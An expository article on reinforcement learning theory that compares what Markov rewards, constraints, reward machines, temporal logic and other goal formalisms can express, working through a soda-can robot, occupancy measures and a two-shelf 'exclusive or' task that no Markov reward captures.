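# What Different Reinforcement Learning Formalisms Can Express: Markov Rewards, Constraints, Reward Machines and Temporal Logic

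## What is a Markov decision process, and which ways of stating a goal are compared?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act over a long sequence of steps. A designer usually tells the agent what to aim for with a reward function, which assigns a number to each step, and the agent learns to make the total as large as it can. A notation for stating goals is called a formalism, and researchers have proposed many others, including rewards subject to limits on other quantities, logical formulas about the whole course of events, and long-run averages. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 formalisms and proves, for every pair, whether each can state every goal the other can. All 17 use the same model of the world,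 the Markov decision process (MDP), which came out of operations research in the 1950s.

### A robot with two states

A Markov decision process (MDP) has six parts: a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, a distribution I over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) give the example of an office robot that collects empty soda cans. Its only states are its two battery levels, high and low.

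In a simplified version with round numbers, when the robot's battery is high, it can search for cans or wait for people to bring them. When its battery is low, it can wait or return to its base to recharge. (Sutton and Barto also let it search on a low battery, at the risk of running out of charge.) Searching leaves the battery high or drains it to low, each with probability 1/2. Waiting doesn't change the charge, and recharging always restores it to high. The robot starts with a high battery. The reward is 3 for searching, 1 for waiting and 0 for recharging.

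"Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. If old batteries drained faster than new ones, the state would have to include the battery's age. Similarly, a reward function is Markov when it depends only on the latest transition, meaning the state, the action and the next state. The term "Markov reward" includes both such a function and the way its rewards are combined, which is to sum them with a constant discount factor and average over everything that might happen.

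S, A, T and I describe how the world works, while R and γ describe what somebody wants from it. Subramani and colleagues therefore call the first four components the environment. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) makes a related distinction between a task and the reward function used to convey it. In its example, Alice has a task in mind and writes a reward function to convey it to Bob, a learning agent.

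When the environment is defined separately from the goal, a goal can be anything that ranks the possible policies, or ways of behaving, in that environment. The ranking has to be a total preorder, which means that any two policies can be compared, ties are allowed, and if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. One formalism expresses another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking that the other can.

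### Policies, returns and the discount factor

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In a stationary policy, the choice depends only on the current state and may be random. We will use two stationary policies for the robot. The "recharger" searches when the battery is high and recharges when it is low. The "idler" also searches when the battery is high, but waits forever once it is low.

A history-dependent policy can depend on everything that has happened so far. One example is a "late starter" that waits at the first step and then behaves like the recharger. The battery is high at both of the first two steps, so a policy that depends only on the battery level cannot distinguish them. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) points out that history-dependent policies occur in practice, for example when a system combines several policies or updates its policy while it runs. Subramani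 and colleagues still rank only stationary policies, because common algorithms such as Q-learning produce nothing else.

Running a policy in an environment yields a trajectory, an infinite sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on of states and actions. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Suppose γ = 0.5 and the recharger's trajectory begins with a search, a second search that drains the battery, and a trip to the charger. These three steps contribute 3 + 1.5 + 0 = 4.5 to the return. The battery drains at random, so another run of the same policy may go differently. The expected return J(π) of a policy π is the average of G over all its trajectories, each weighted by its probability.

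The discount factor γ determines how much future rewards count. At γ = 0.5, a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth as much as an immediate one. At 0.9 it counts for 35 per cent as much, and at 0.99 for 90 per cent. At γ = 0 the agent considers only the immediate reward, and Sutton and Barto call it "myopic". Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards over infinitely many steps finite. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is 2 at γ = 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99.

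A reward function states a goal only together with its discount factor γ, because changing γ can change which policy is better even when the rewards stay the same. In the robot's case, a trip to the charger gives up one unit of reward now for later searches worth 3 each. At γ = 0.9 the recharger has an expected return of 20.7 and the idler 13.6. At γ = 0.5 the recharger is only slightly ahead, with 4.8 against 4.67, and the two policies tie at exactly γ = 0.4. At γ = 0.2 the idler is better, with 3.47 against 3.41.

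### The occupancy measure

Most proofs about formalisms replace the policy by a list of numbers, its occupancy measure. For each transition (s, a, s′) the list gives the expected number of times the policy makes that transition, where a transition at step t counts as γᵗ instead of 1:

m(π)[s, a, s′] = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a, sₜ₊₁ = s′)

For the recharger at γ = 0.5 this takes two short equations. Let h be the discounted expected number of steps that begin on a high battery, and l the number that begin on a low one. The start contributes 1 to h. After that, the robot arrives at a high battery half the time from high and every time from low, and each arrival comes one step later, which costs a factor of 0.5:

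h = 1 + 0.5 × (0.5h + l)

l = 0.5 × 0.5h

The solution is h = 1.6 and l = 0.4. Since a search is equally likely to end on a high or a low battery, the 1.6 splits into 0.8 and 0.8. Cesa-Bianchi (2025), in *Discounted MDP*, calls equations of this type flow constraints. They require the amount leaving a state to equal the amount that started there plus the discounted amount that came in. The table lists the results for all three policies.

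| Transition | Reward | Recharger | Idler | Late starter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high, search, high | 3 | 0.8 | 2/3 | 0.4 |
| high, search, low | 3 | 0.8 | 2/3 | 0.4 |
| high, wait, high | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| low, wait, low | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| low, recharge, high | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Sum of the entries | | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rewards times entries, added up | | 4.8 | 4.67 | 3.4 |

Each policy's entries add up to 2, which is 1/(1−γ). *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) contains a short proof that this always happens: at step t the agent makes exactly one transition, so step t adds γᵗ to the total whatever the policy does. (Some authors multiply everything by 1−γ so that the entries sum to 1, and some count state-action pairs instead of full transitions. Neither choice affects the arguments.)

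The last row of the table is the important one. Multiply each reward by the matching entry of the occupancy measure, add up the products, and the result is the expected return. If R also denotes the vector of all the rewards, then

J(π) = R · m(π)

where the dot is the ordinary dot product of two vectors. The proof is a change in the order of adding up. By definition, J(π) is the expected value of Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). The expected reward at step t is the sum, over all transitions, of the transition's reward times the probability of making it at step t. So J(π) is a double sum, over steps and over transitions. Add up over the steps first. For a given transition the reward is the same number at every step, so it comes out in front, and what remains is Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a, sₜ₊₁ = s′), the entry of m(π). The lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* go through the same derivation line by line,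 and justify the exchange of an infinite sum with an expectation by the dominated convergence theorem, which applies because the rewards are bounded and γ is below 1.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes the identity as two steps: m turns the policy into a point in space, and R then acts on that point as a linear function. The map from policies to points captures all the complexity of the environment, including its randomness and its feedback from one step to the next. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the points form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents. A reward vector defines a direction in that space, and the best policies are those whose points lie farthest along it.

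J is linear in the occupancy measure, but not in the probabilities with which a policy chooses its actions. Suppose the robot tosses a coin once at the start to choose between the recharger and idler policies, then keeps to that choice. Its occupancy measure is halfway between theirs, and so is its expected return, at 4.73. If it instead tosses a coin every time it finds the battery low, the expected return is 4.75, because a robot that waits still has a low battery and soon gets another toss.

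The robot with the single coin has to remember how the coin fell, but there is a stationary policy with the same occupancy measure. The probability it gives each action in a state is the discounted count of that action in that state divided by the discounted count of the state. When the battery is low, this policy waits with probability 5/8 and recharges with probability 3/8. The same calculation works for every history-dependent policy. Laroche and Tachet Des Combes (2023), in *On the Occupancy Measure of Non-Markovian Policies in Continuous MDPs*, note that textbooks have reported this equivalence for decades for countable states and actions. A different starting distribution may require a different stationary policy.

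The recipe turns the late starter into a stationary policy that waits on a high battery with probability 5/9, searches with probability 4/9, and always recharges on a low battery. This policy has the same column in the table as the late starter and the same expected return of 3.4, and the two would also have equal returns under any other reward vector at γ = 0.5. But the late starter waits exactly once, at the beginning, whereas the stationary policy may search straight away or wait five times in a row. The occupancy measure is the same for both because it records how often each action is taken in each state, but not in what order.

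### Other ways to rank policies

According to the reward hypothesis, everything people mean by a goal can be expressed as maximising an expected sum of rewards. But people also describe their goals in other ways, and each rival formalism is based on one of these.

Delivering parcels quickly while staying within a budget is a goal with a constraint. A constrained MDP expresses such a goal with one reward to maximise and one or more other totals, such as money spent or energy used, whose expected values must stay within set limits.

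A hospital may want its delivery cart to be both fast and quiet. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, each goal has its own reward function, and a separate rule combines the expected returns into one ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate give examples of such rules. One ranks each policy by its lowest expected return. Another, applied to the cart, would rank policies by speed and use noise only to break ties.

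"Fetch coffee, then go to the office" is a goal in which order matters. In a grid world from *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), an agent gets a reward of 1 if it steps left to the coffee machine, steps back and walks down to the office. If it walks straight to the office, it ends on the same square but gets no reward. A reward machine handles this with a small automaton that tracks progress, here whether the agent already has the coffee, and switches between reward functions accordingly. The version of this example in *Reward Machines* (2020) also requires the agent not to break any decorations.

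Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express goals that concern the whole trajectory, such as "never enter the server room". A designer uses its symbols for "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to write a formula that is either true or false of each infinite trajectory. A policy's score is the probability that its trajectory satisfies the formula.

The owner of a bottling plant may care about long-run output per hour but not about a slow first morning. Limit-average reward formalizes this kind of goal. It is the average reward per step as the number of steps grows without end, with no discounting.

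Other goals concern risk. A courier may prefer a round that is certain to bring in 5 to one that brings in 11 or nothing with equal chances, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Skalse and Abate use these figures to illustrate risk aversion. Such preferences are usually expressed with a utility of the return, a function that transforms each trajectory's return before averaging. If the function is the square root, the safe round has an expected utility of 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. A function can also be applied after averaging. For example, a manager who is content with any robot that collects an average of 20 cans a day, and gives no credit for more, is applying a function to the expected return.

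Finally, a security firm may want a robot that patrols the whole building and stays hard to predict. A regularised objective is the Markov reward plus a term that depends on the policy's action probabilities. The most common term is entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its choices evenly over the actions and zero when it always picks the same action.

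## When does one formalism count as able to express another?

Whether a reward function gives an agent the same task as the logical formula it replaces depends on what has to stay the same. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, point out that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences between policies that the whole reward function produces. If the soda-can robot earned 7 for searching, 3 for waiting and 1 for recharging, instead of 3, 1 and 0, the expected return of every policy would double and then rise by 1/(1−γ). The policies would keep the same ranking, so the goal would be the same.

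Researchers have defined a task by its best policy, a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of trajectories or an ordering of policies. Markov rewards can express almost any task under the first definition and far fewer under the others.

### The same best policy

Let π* be any deterministic stationary policy, sensible or not. Pay the agent 1 whenever it takes the action that π* prescribes, and 0 otherwise:

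R(s, a) = 1 if a = π*(s), and 0 if not.

An agent that follows π* earns 1 at every step, so its expected return is 1/(1−γ). Any other policy π loses 1 at each step where it departs from π*, which gives

J(π) = 1/(1−γ) − Σₜ γᵗ P(aₜ ≠ π*(sₜ)).

No term in the sum is negative, so no policy can do better than π*. For γ above 0, a policy can equal π* only if every term is zero, which means that it matches π* in every state the agent visits. So π* is the only best policy, apart from policies that differ from it only in states the agent never reaches. Abel and colleagues give an example of this exception with two states, one of them unreachable. The exception does not arise if "best" means best from every possible starting state.

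The recipe works even for the idler, which never recharges. At γ = 0.5, this copying reward gives the idler a return of 2, the recharger 1.6 and the late starter 0.8. The reward doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so the idler would still get the highest return if the battery drained faster.

Markov rewards still cannot express some tasks. Skalse and Abate prove that a set of policies can be the complete set of optimal policies for some Markov reward only if it contains every policy that follows some list of permitted actions for each state, and no others. This includes policies that choose at random among permitted actions. Any such list can be expressed by giving a reward of 0 for a permitted action and −1 for any other. Conversely, all optimal policies have the same action values, so the permitted actions in each state are those with the highest value. No Markov reward can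 therefore make "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because always playing rock would be just as good.

### Acceptable policies and ordered trajectories

Abel and colleagues object that specifying only a best policy leaves out much of what a designer wants. Their example is a small grid world with a goal square and a fire square. A task defined only by the best route to the goal does not distinguish between an agent that walks straight into the fire and one that stays at the start forever, though most designers would care about the difference.

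One remedy is to divide the deterministic policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Abel and colleagues consider two criteria for whether a reward matches this division. Under the "equal" criterion, all acceptable policies must be optimal and all unacceptable ones must be suboptimal. Under the "range" criterion, every acceptable policy must have a higher value than every unacceptable one, but acceptable policies may differ in value.

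A set of acceptable policies can be expressible under the range criterion but not under the equal criterion. Suppose an environment has two states and two actions, every policy visits both states, and every policy is acceptable except the one that always takes action 2. A reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 satisfies the range criterion, because only the unacceptable policy gets no reward. No reward satisfies the equal criterion. In each state, some acceptable policies take action 1 and others take action 2, so both actions would have to be optimal in both states. The unacceptable policy would then be optimal too.

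A designer may instead want to rank trajectories. Abel and colleagues consider rankings of trajectories of a fixed length, and a reward function matches a ranking if the trajectories' discounted sums of rewards come in the same order. The designer can use such a ranking to specify that the agent should reach the goal safely within 30 steps or, failing that, a subgoal within 20.

However, ranking trajectories doesn't settle how to treat chance. A courier who prefers earning 11 to earning 5, and 5 to nothing, may choose either the coin toss between 11 and nothing or a certain 5. Both choices fit the same ranking of trajectories, but they lead to opposite rankings of the two rounds.

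### The full ordering of policies

Skalse and Abate, like Subramani and colleagues, set a stricter requirement, that the new goal must rank all stationary policies exactly as the old one did. The main reason both give is that training rarely finds the best policy. Skalse and Abate note that finding a global optimum is usually not feasible in robotics, so the reward must also correctly rank the imperfect policies that training might produce.

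The robot example shows what can go wrong. At γ = 0.9, the recharger is the best policy under both the original rewards and the copying reward built from that policy. Another policy, the "loafer", always recharges when the battery is low, but when the battery is high it searches only one time in five and otherwise waits.

| Policy | Expected return, original rewards | Expected return, copying reward |
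|---|---|---|
| Recharger | 20.7 | 10 |
| Idler | 13.6 | 1.8 |
| Loafer | 12.8 | 2.7 |

The original rewards rank the idler above the loafer, but the copying reward reverses that order because it counts departures from the best policy and ignores how much of the original reward each one loses. If training on the copying reward ends with one of these two policies, the designer gets the loafer, which is the worse one.

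Subramani and colleagues also prefer the full ordering because it is the most detailed standard they know of. An acceptable set only separates the policies above a cutoff from those below it, without ranking the policies within each group. Any difference between formalisms that appears in acceptable sets therefore also appears in policy orderings.

Requiring a full ordering of policies may be too strict, because it has to compare every pair, and people may have no view on many pairs. Abel and colleagues accept partial orderings, which leave some pairs unranked. Abel and Ho cite the economist Robert Aumann and the philosopher Ruth Chang, who both argued against assuming that a person can always compare two options. The requirement also treats all errors alike, so a reward fails whether it swaps two hopeless policies or gets the best policy wrong.

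The argument from imperfect training doesn't always require a full ordering either. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines an intermediate standard, robustness, under which policies close to optimal for the new goal must also be close to optimal for the old one. Robustness is enough if training nearly succeeds, but the full ordering matters when training might stop anywhere, as it did with the loafer. So when a formalism fails to reproduce an ordering, how much the failure matters depends on which policies end up in the wrong order.

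### What the definition requires

Subramani and colleagues write Ord_X(E) for the set of all policy orderings that formalism X can produce in environment E. Formalism X expresses formalism Y when

Ord_X(E) ⊇ Ord_Y(E) for every finite environment E.

The symbol ⊇ means that the first set contains everything in the second.

Proving that X expresses Y requires a construction that works in every environment. Sometimes this is easy. For example, regularised objectives express Markov rewards because setting the weight of the extra term to zero leaves only the Markov reward, which gives the same expected returns and therefore the same ordering.

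A proof that X does not express Y needs only one environment and one ordering, but it must show that no goal in X produces that ordering there. One example uses a toy formalism, "myopic reward", which is Markov reward with the discount factor always set to 0. The recharger and the idler both begin by searching, so they tie under every myopic reward. A Markov reward with γ = 0.5 can put the recharger ahead, so myopic reward does not express Markov reward.

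Markov reward expresses myopic reward, because a designer can set γ = 0. When X expresses Y but Y does not express X, X is strictly more expressive than Y.

Two formalisms are incomparable when each can produce an ordering that the other cannot, as with myopic reward and limit-average reward. With the original rewards, the recharger earns 2 per step in the long run and the idler earns 1, so limit-average reward separates two policies that myopic reward cannot. In an environment where the agent chooses between two doors into the same room and has no choices after that, myopic reward can favour one door, but under limit-average reward the first step makes no difference and all policies tie.

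Two formalisms are equivalent when each expresses the other. Rewards for transitions, R(s, a, s′), are equivalent to rewards for actions, R(s, a). Any reward for actions is a reward for transitions that ignores the next state. Averaging a reward for transitions over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, turns it into a reward for actions. For example, if a robot earns 6 for a search that leaves its battery high and 0 for one that drains it, and the two outcomes are equally likely, then a reward of 3 for every search gives the same expected reward.

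This replacement works only while the probabilities stay the same. If a search drained the battery one time in four, the right number would be 4.5. The definition allows this, because X may state the goal differently in each environment. Skalse and Abate discuss the instruction to always be able to return to the starting state. For any given transition function, some reward function produces the right ordering, but no single reward function does so for all transition functions. Abel and colleagues likewise prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but none that suits them all.

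A learning agent usually doesn't know the transition probabilities, and its designer may not know them either. A proof that one formalism can express another may therefore give a construction that nobody can carry out in practice, because it depends on those probabilities. To avoid this, Alur and colleagues require one construction that works whatever the probabilities are, and *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) adopts the same condition. The definition that Subramani and colleagues use also ignores the limits of computers. They acknowledge that one of their proofs relies on distinguishing real numbers that are arbitrarily close together.

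### Expressing a goal and translating it

The definition compares two formalisms in the same environment, whereas much practical work changes the environment so that a simpler formalism is enough.

At any discount factor, the late starter has the same occupancy measure as some stationary policy, so no Markov reward can make it the only optimal policy.

We can add one bit to the state that records whether the robot has made its first move. The late starter is then a stationary policy that waits on the first move, and afterwards searches when the battery is high and recharges when it is low. The copying reward from the earlier proof makes it the only best policy. So Markov reward can single out the late starter in this larger environment, though not in the original one.

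The same technique handles rewards that depend on the past. *Implementation and Comparison of Solution Methods for Decision Processes with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2012) gives the example of a reward given only the first time an agent achieves something, for which one extra bit is again enough. A stationary policy for the larger process becomes a history-dependent policy for the original one, because the agent must remember the bit itself. Automata can keep track of the relevant history when the reward depends on the past in more complicated ways. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) combines the states of the environment with those of the automata, and proves that an optimal policy for the combined process yields an optimal policy for the original problem.

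We say that one formalism *expresses* another only when the environment stays the same. A *translation* is a construction that may enlarge the state. When it does, it consists of a larger environment, a goal for that environment, and a rule that turns policies for the larger environment into policies for the original. Alur and colleagues call this a reduction and add conditions that make it usable for learning. Each new state must contain an original state, and a program must be able to run the new process by taking steps in the original one, without knowing the original's transition probabilities.

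A successful translation does not contradict a proof that one formalism fails to express another. In the original environment E, the robot has two actions in each of two states, which gives four deterministic stationary policies. With the extra bit there are three states, because the battery cannot be low on the first move, and therefore eight such policies. An ordering of these eight policies is not an ordering of the original four, so it cannot belong to Ord_X(E).

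### Which policies, and which discount factor?

Results also depend on which policies a goal has to rank and on whether the designer may choose the discount factor. The main papers make different choices.

| Work | What has to match | Policies | Discount factor | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abel and colleagues | Acceptable set, or partial ordering of policies or trajectories | Stationary, deterministic | Usually fixed | Fixed |
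| Skalse and Abate | Full policy ordering | Stationary, may be random | Fixed | Fixed |
| Subramani and colleagues | Full policy ordering | Stationary, may be random | Free | Fixed |
| Alur and colleagues | Optimal policies | History-dependent | Free | Fixed or enlarged |

If X fails to express Y for stationary policies, it also fails when history-dependent policies are included, because a goal in X that ranked all policies correctly would rank the stationary ones correctly too. But X may express Y for stationary policies and fail when history-dependent policies are added, because a goal in X must then rank more policies correctly. At γ = 0.5, for example, the late starter has the same occupancy measure as a stationary policy that waits on a high battery with probability 5/9, so a goal that depends only on the occupancy measure must rank the two equally. A reward machine that gives a reward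 of 1 for waiting on the first move, and nothing afterwards, ranks the late starter higher, with an expected return of 1 compared with 5/9 for the stationary policy.

Proving that a formalism fails at one discount factor leaves open whether it would succeed at another. At γ = 0, no reward can separate the recharger from the idler, but at γ = 0.5 the original rewards do. Abel and colleagues show that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, even when the designer may choose γ. This freedom lets Markov reward produce more orderings, but it also makes Markov reward harder for other formalisms to express, because they have to reproduce its orderings for every value of γ.

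## What can a Markov reward function not express?

The standard example of a task that no Markov reward can express at any discount factor has only two states and two actions. Abel and colleagues modelled it on "exclusive or", the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Subramani and colleagues adapted the example to a random starting state.

### Two shelves and two colours

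Suppose a robot travels between a left shelf and a right shelf. At each shelf it puts down a red box (action a) or a blue box (action b), and both actions take it to the other shelf. It starts at each shelf with probability 1/2. The owner wants one shelf for each colour, but doesn't mind which shelf is red.

The robot has four deterministic stationary policies. We name each one by its action at the left shelf and then at the right, so ab puts red boxes on the left and blue boxes on the right. The owner accepts ab and ba and rejects aa and bb.

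With γ = 0.9, the discount weights of all the steps in a run add up to 10. At every step the robot is equally likely to be at either shelf, so each shelf gets an expected weight of 5, all of which goes to the action the policy takes there.

| Shelf and action | aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, a | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| left, b | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| right, a | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| right, b | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

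Adding the columns for ab and ba gives 5 in every row, and so does adding the columns for aa and bb:

m(ab) + m(ba) = m(aa) + m(bb)

Taking the dot product of both sides with any reward vector R turns the occupancy measures into expected returns:

J(ab) + J(ba) = J(aa) + J(bb)

If ab and ba each had a higher return than both aa and bb, the left side would be larger than the right. So no Markov reward can rank both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones.

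A designer might try a reward of 1 for red on the left and 1 for blue on the right. Then ab earns 10, aa and bb earn 5 each, and ba earns nothing, although the owner likes it as much as ab. Any extra reward that raises the return of ba also raises the return of aa or bb. Changing γ doesn't fix this, because it only replaces every 5 in the table with 1/(2(1−γ)).

This proof relies on the robot spending equal time at both shelves. Abel and colleagues state that the task remains inexpressible whatever the transition probabilities are, and the policy improvement theorem, a basic result about MDPs, shows why. If a policy is not optimal from every state, the theorem guarantees that changing its action in some single state leaves it at least as good from every state. The policies ab and ba cannot both be optimal from every state, because then both actions would be optimal at both shelves and all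 four policies would tie. So for at least one of them, changing the action at one shelf produces a policy, either aa or bb, that is at least as good from every state.

### What linearity allows and excludes

The example fails because expected return is linear in the occupancy measure. To see what this means for the robot, let p be the probability that it puts down a blue box at the left shelf, and q the same probability at the right shelf. The occupancy of "left, b" is then 5p and that of "right, b" is 5q, so the stationary policies fill a square with the four deterministic policies at its corners. Let x be the reward for blue minus the reward for red at the left shelf, and y the same difference at the right. Then

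J = J(aa) + 5xp + 5yq

Policies with the same return lie on a straight line across the square, and the lines for different returns are parallel. The designer can choose only the direction of the lines and which way the return increases. Since ab and ba are at opposite corners, no straight line can separate them from aa and bb. In a larger environment, the square becomes a higher-dimensional polytope, and the lines become parallel flat slices through it.

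The return is linear in the occupancy measure, so along the line between two occupancy measures it rises steadily, falls steadily or stays the same. A point halfway between two others can therefore never be better than both or worse than both. This means a Markov reward cannot express a preference for equal numbers of red and blue boxes on the left shelf, or make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. It also cannot express goals with a cutoff, because the return cannot rise for the first half of a line and then level off.

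Because the slices are parallel, the same change in the occupancy measure has the same value wherever it starts. Going from aa to ab and going from ba to bb both move 5 units from red to blue on the right shelf. The owner welcomes the first change and objects to the second, but a Markov reward must give both the same value. The value of an action can still depend on what the policy does later, because the later behaviour changes the occupancy measure. For example, the soda-can robot's trip to the charger is useful only if it searches afterwards.

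The four policies in the two-shelf environment can be ranked in 75 ways when ties are allowed, and Markov rewards can produce 17 of these rankings. There are 15 possible non-empty sets of acceptable policies. If all acceptable policies must be equally good, Markov rewards can express nine of these sets: the four single policies, the four pairs that agree at one shelf, and the set of all four. If the acceptable policies only have to be better than the rest, Markov rewards can also express the four sets of three, but they still cannot express "different colours" or "the same colour".

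Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, gives a general test for this looser criterion. Take a finite list of good policies and a finite list of bad ones, and draw the convex hull of each list's occupancy measures, which is the smallest region without dents that contains them. Some Markov reward puts all the good policies above a threshold and all the bad ones below it exactly when the two hulls do not meet. For the shelves, the hulls are the two diagonals of the square, which cross in the middle. (Miura also shows that two constraints, instead of one threshold, are enough to pick out the acceptable policies.)

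A similar test works for a list of strict preferences between pairs of policies. For each preference, we subtract the worse policy's occupancy measure from the better one's. We then consider weighted sums of these differences in which no weight is negative and at least one is positive. By Gordan's theorem on linear inequalities, some Markov reward with that discount factor satisfies the whole list if and only if none of these sums is zero. When a list fails, the cause is therefore an identity like the one for the shelves, although it may involve many more policies.

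### Three kinds of task

Abel and colleagues prove that no Markov reward function can express some sets of acceptable policies, some partial orderings of policies and some orderings of trajectories. They use "exclusive or" as the example in all three cases. A set of acceptable policies is a partial ordering with two levels, so the proof above applies to both.

For trajectories, suppose the robot starts at the left shelf and takes two steps. The owner prefers red then blue, or blue then red, to two boxes of the same colour. The returns of the two good trajectories are

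R(left, a) + γR(right, b) and R(left, b) + γR(right, a)

and those of the two bad trajectories are

R(left, a) + γR(right, a) and R(left, b) + γR(right, b)

The two good trajectories have the same combined reward as the two bad ones, so they cannot both have higher rewards than the bad ones. This version is deterministic and ends after two steps, so neither randomness nor an infinite horizon causes the problem.

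Another example is the task "always move in the same direction" in a grid world where the state is the agent's position. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction. No Markov reward function can make these the only optimal policies, because a policy that goes north in some squares and east in others would also be optimal.

A Markov reward function still cannot express this task if the four policies are allowed to differ in value. Abel and colleagues use the policy improvement theorem to show that an expressible set of acceptable policies must be connected, meaning that one can get from any acceptable policy to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without passing through an unacceptable policy. "Always north" and "always east" differ in every square, and the policies between them are all unacceptable.

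Connectedness alone doesn't guarantee that a Markov reward exists. Suppose the robot cycles through three shelves in a fixed order, starting at a random one. The owner accepts aaa, aab, abb and bbb, each of which differs from the next at only one shelf. But aaa and bbb together have the same total occupancy as the unacceptable aba and bab, so the same argument as before rules out a Markov reward.

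### Finding a reward or proving that none exists

Abel and colleagues also give a procedure that settles the question for any finite environment and any listed set of acceptable policies. It relies on what they call the fringe, which consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state. For the criterion that all acceptable policies must be equally good, the procedure is:

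1. List the acceptable policies and the fringe.
2. Compute the occupancy measure of each of these policies.
3. Treat the rewards as unknowns. Require all acceptable policies to have the same expected return, and every fringe policy to fall short of it by at least ε.
4. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is positive, these rewards express the task. If it is not, no Markov reward does.

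Expected return is linear in the rewards as well as in the occupancy measure, so step 4 is a linear program, a type of problem that computers can solve in polynomial time. (The rewards need upper and lower limits, or doubling them all would double ε without end.)

For the two shelves, the fringe consists of aa and bb. The program requires J(aa) + ε and J(bb) + ε to be no more than the common return of ab and ba. Adding the two conditions gives

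J(aa) + J(bb) + 2ε ≤ J(ab) + J(ba)

Since the two sums of returns are equal, ε cannot be positive, and the procedure correctly reports that there is no reward.

Constraints on the fringe policies are enough because of the policy improvement theorem. Any policy can be turned into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering its return. If the optimal policy were unacceptable, a path from an acceptable policy to it would pass through the fringe, and some fringe policy would be at least as good as an acceptable one. The constraints forbid this, so the optimal policy is acceptable. A path from any unacceptable policy to the optimal one must therefore also pass through the fringe, so the unacceptable policy is no better than some fringe policy.

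This saves a lot of computation, because an environment with 20 states and four actions has more than a trillion deterministic policies, but each acceptable policy has only 60 neighbours. However, the running time is polynomial in the number of acceptable policies, which can be enormous. For example, many policies avoid a fire, because the agent can take any action in squares far from it. The procedure also needs the transition probabilities to compute the occupancy measures.

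Similar programs handle the other kinds of task. A partial ordering of policies gives one constraint for each ranked pair. An ordering of trajectories is simpler because the return of a given trajectory involves no probabilities. If a designer wants one reward function for several environments, a program with the constraints from all of them either finds such a function or shows that none exists.

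The procedures work only if rewards can take any real value. Abel and colleagues prove that when every reward must be 0 or 1, deciding whether any reward function fits a list of policy comparisons is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method works in every case. Their proof translates logic puzzles into reward problems. Solving a puzzle means making each variable true or false so that every clause holds, and a clause holds when at least one of its three conditions is met. In the corresponding MDP, the agent makes a single choice and lands in an end state with a reward of 0 or 1. Each variable has two end states, one for "true" and one for "false". An action that leads to either with equal probability must rank strictly between a sure 0 and a sure 1, so exactly one of the two must have a reward of 1. Further comparisons represent the clauses, so any reward function that satisfies all the comparisons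 gives a solution to the puzzle.

### How often does a Markov reward exist?

Abel and colleagues tested whether inexpressible tasks are rare by running their procedure on random tasks in small environments. The basic environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and random transition probabilities. For each data point, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and counted how many had a suitable reward under the equal criterion and under the looser one. They varied the number of states, the number of actions, the discount factor, the number of acceptable policies, the randomness of the transitions and the "spread" of the acceptable policies.

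In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no reward. Clearly more tasks had one under the looser criterion than under the equal one, and larger sets of acceptable policies were harder to express. The most striking trend was that fewer tasks had a reward when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The researchers controlled this difference by starting from one reference policy and replacing its action at each state with a random one with a set probability. Raising that probability made the policies less alike.

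The experiment shows that inexpressible tasks occur beyond a few specially built examples, but it does not measure how often a designer would meet one, because it drew policies at random and people do not choose their goals that way. If the acceptable policies for a task are mostly similar, the result on spread suggests that a random sample overstates the problem. Abel and colleagues also warn that the trends probably depend on the environments they used.

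A second experiment tested whether an agent can learn from a reward designed by the procedure. It used a grid of four by three squares with a wall, a goal and a fire, where each move goes sideways 35 per cent of the time. The task had two acceptable policies, both extremely cautious. Next to the fire, they choose a direction that cannot take them into it and wait for a slip to carry them forward. Agents were trained with Q-learning on either the designed reward or the usual one, which is +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. Training lasted 250 episodes of ten steps and was repeated 50 times.

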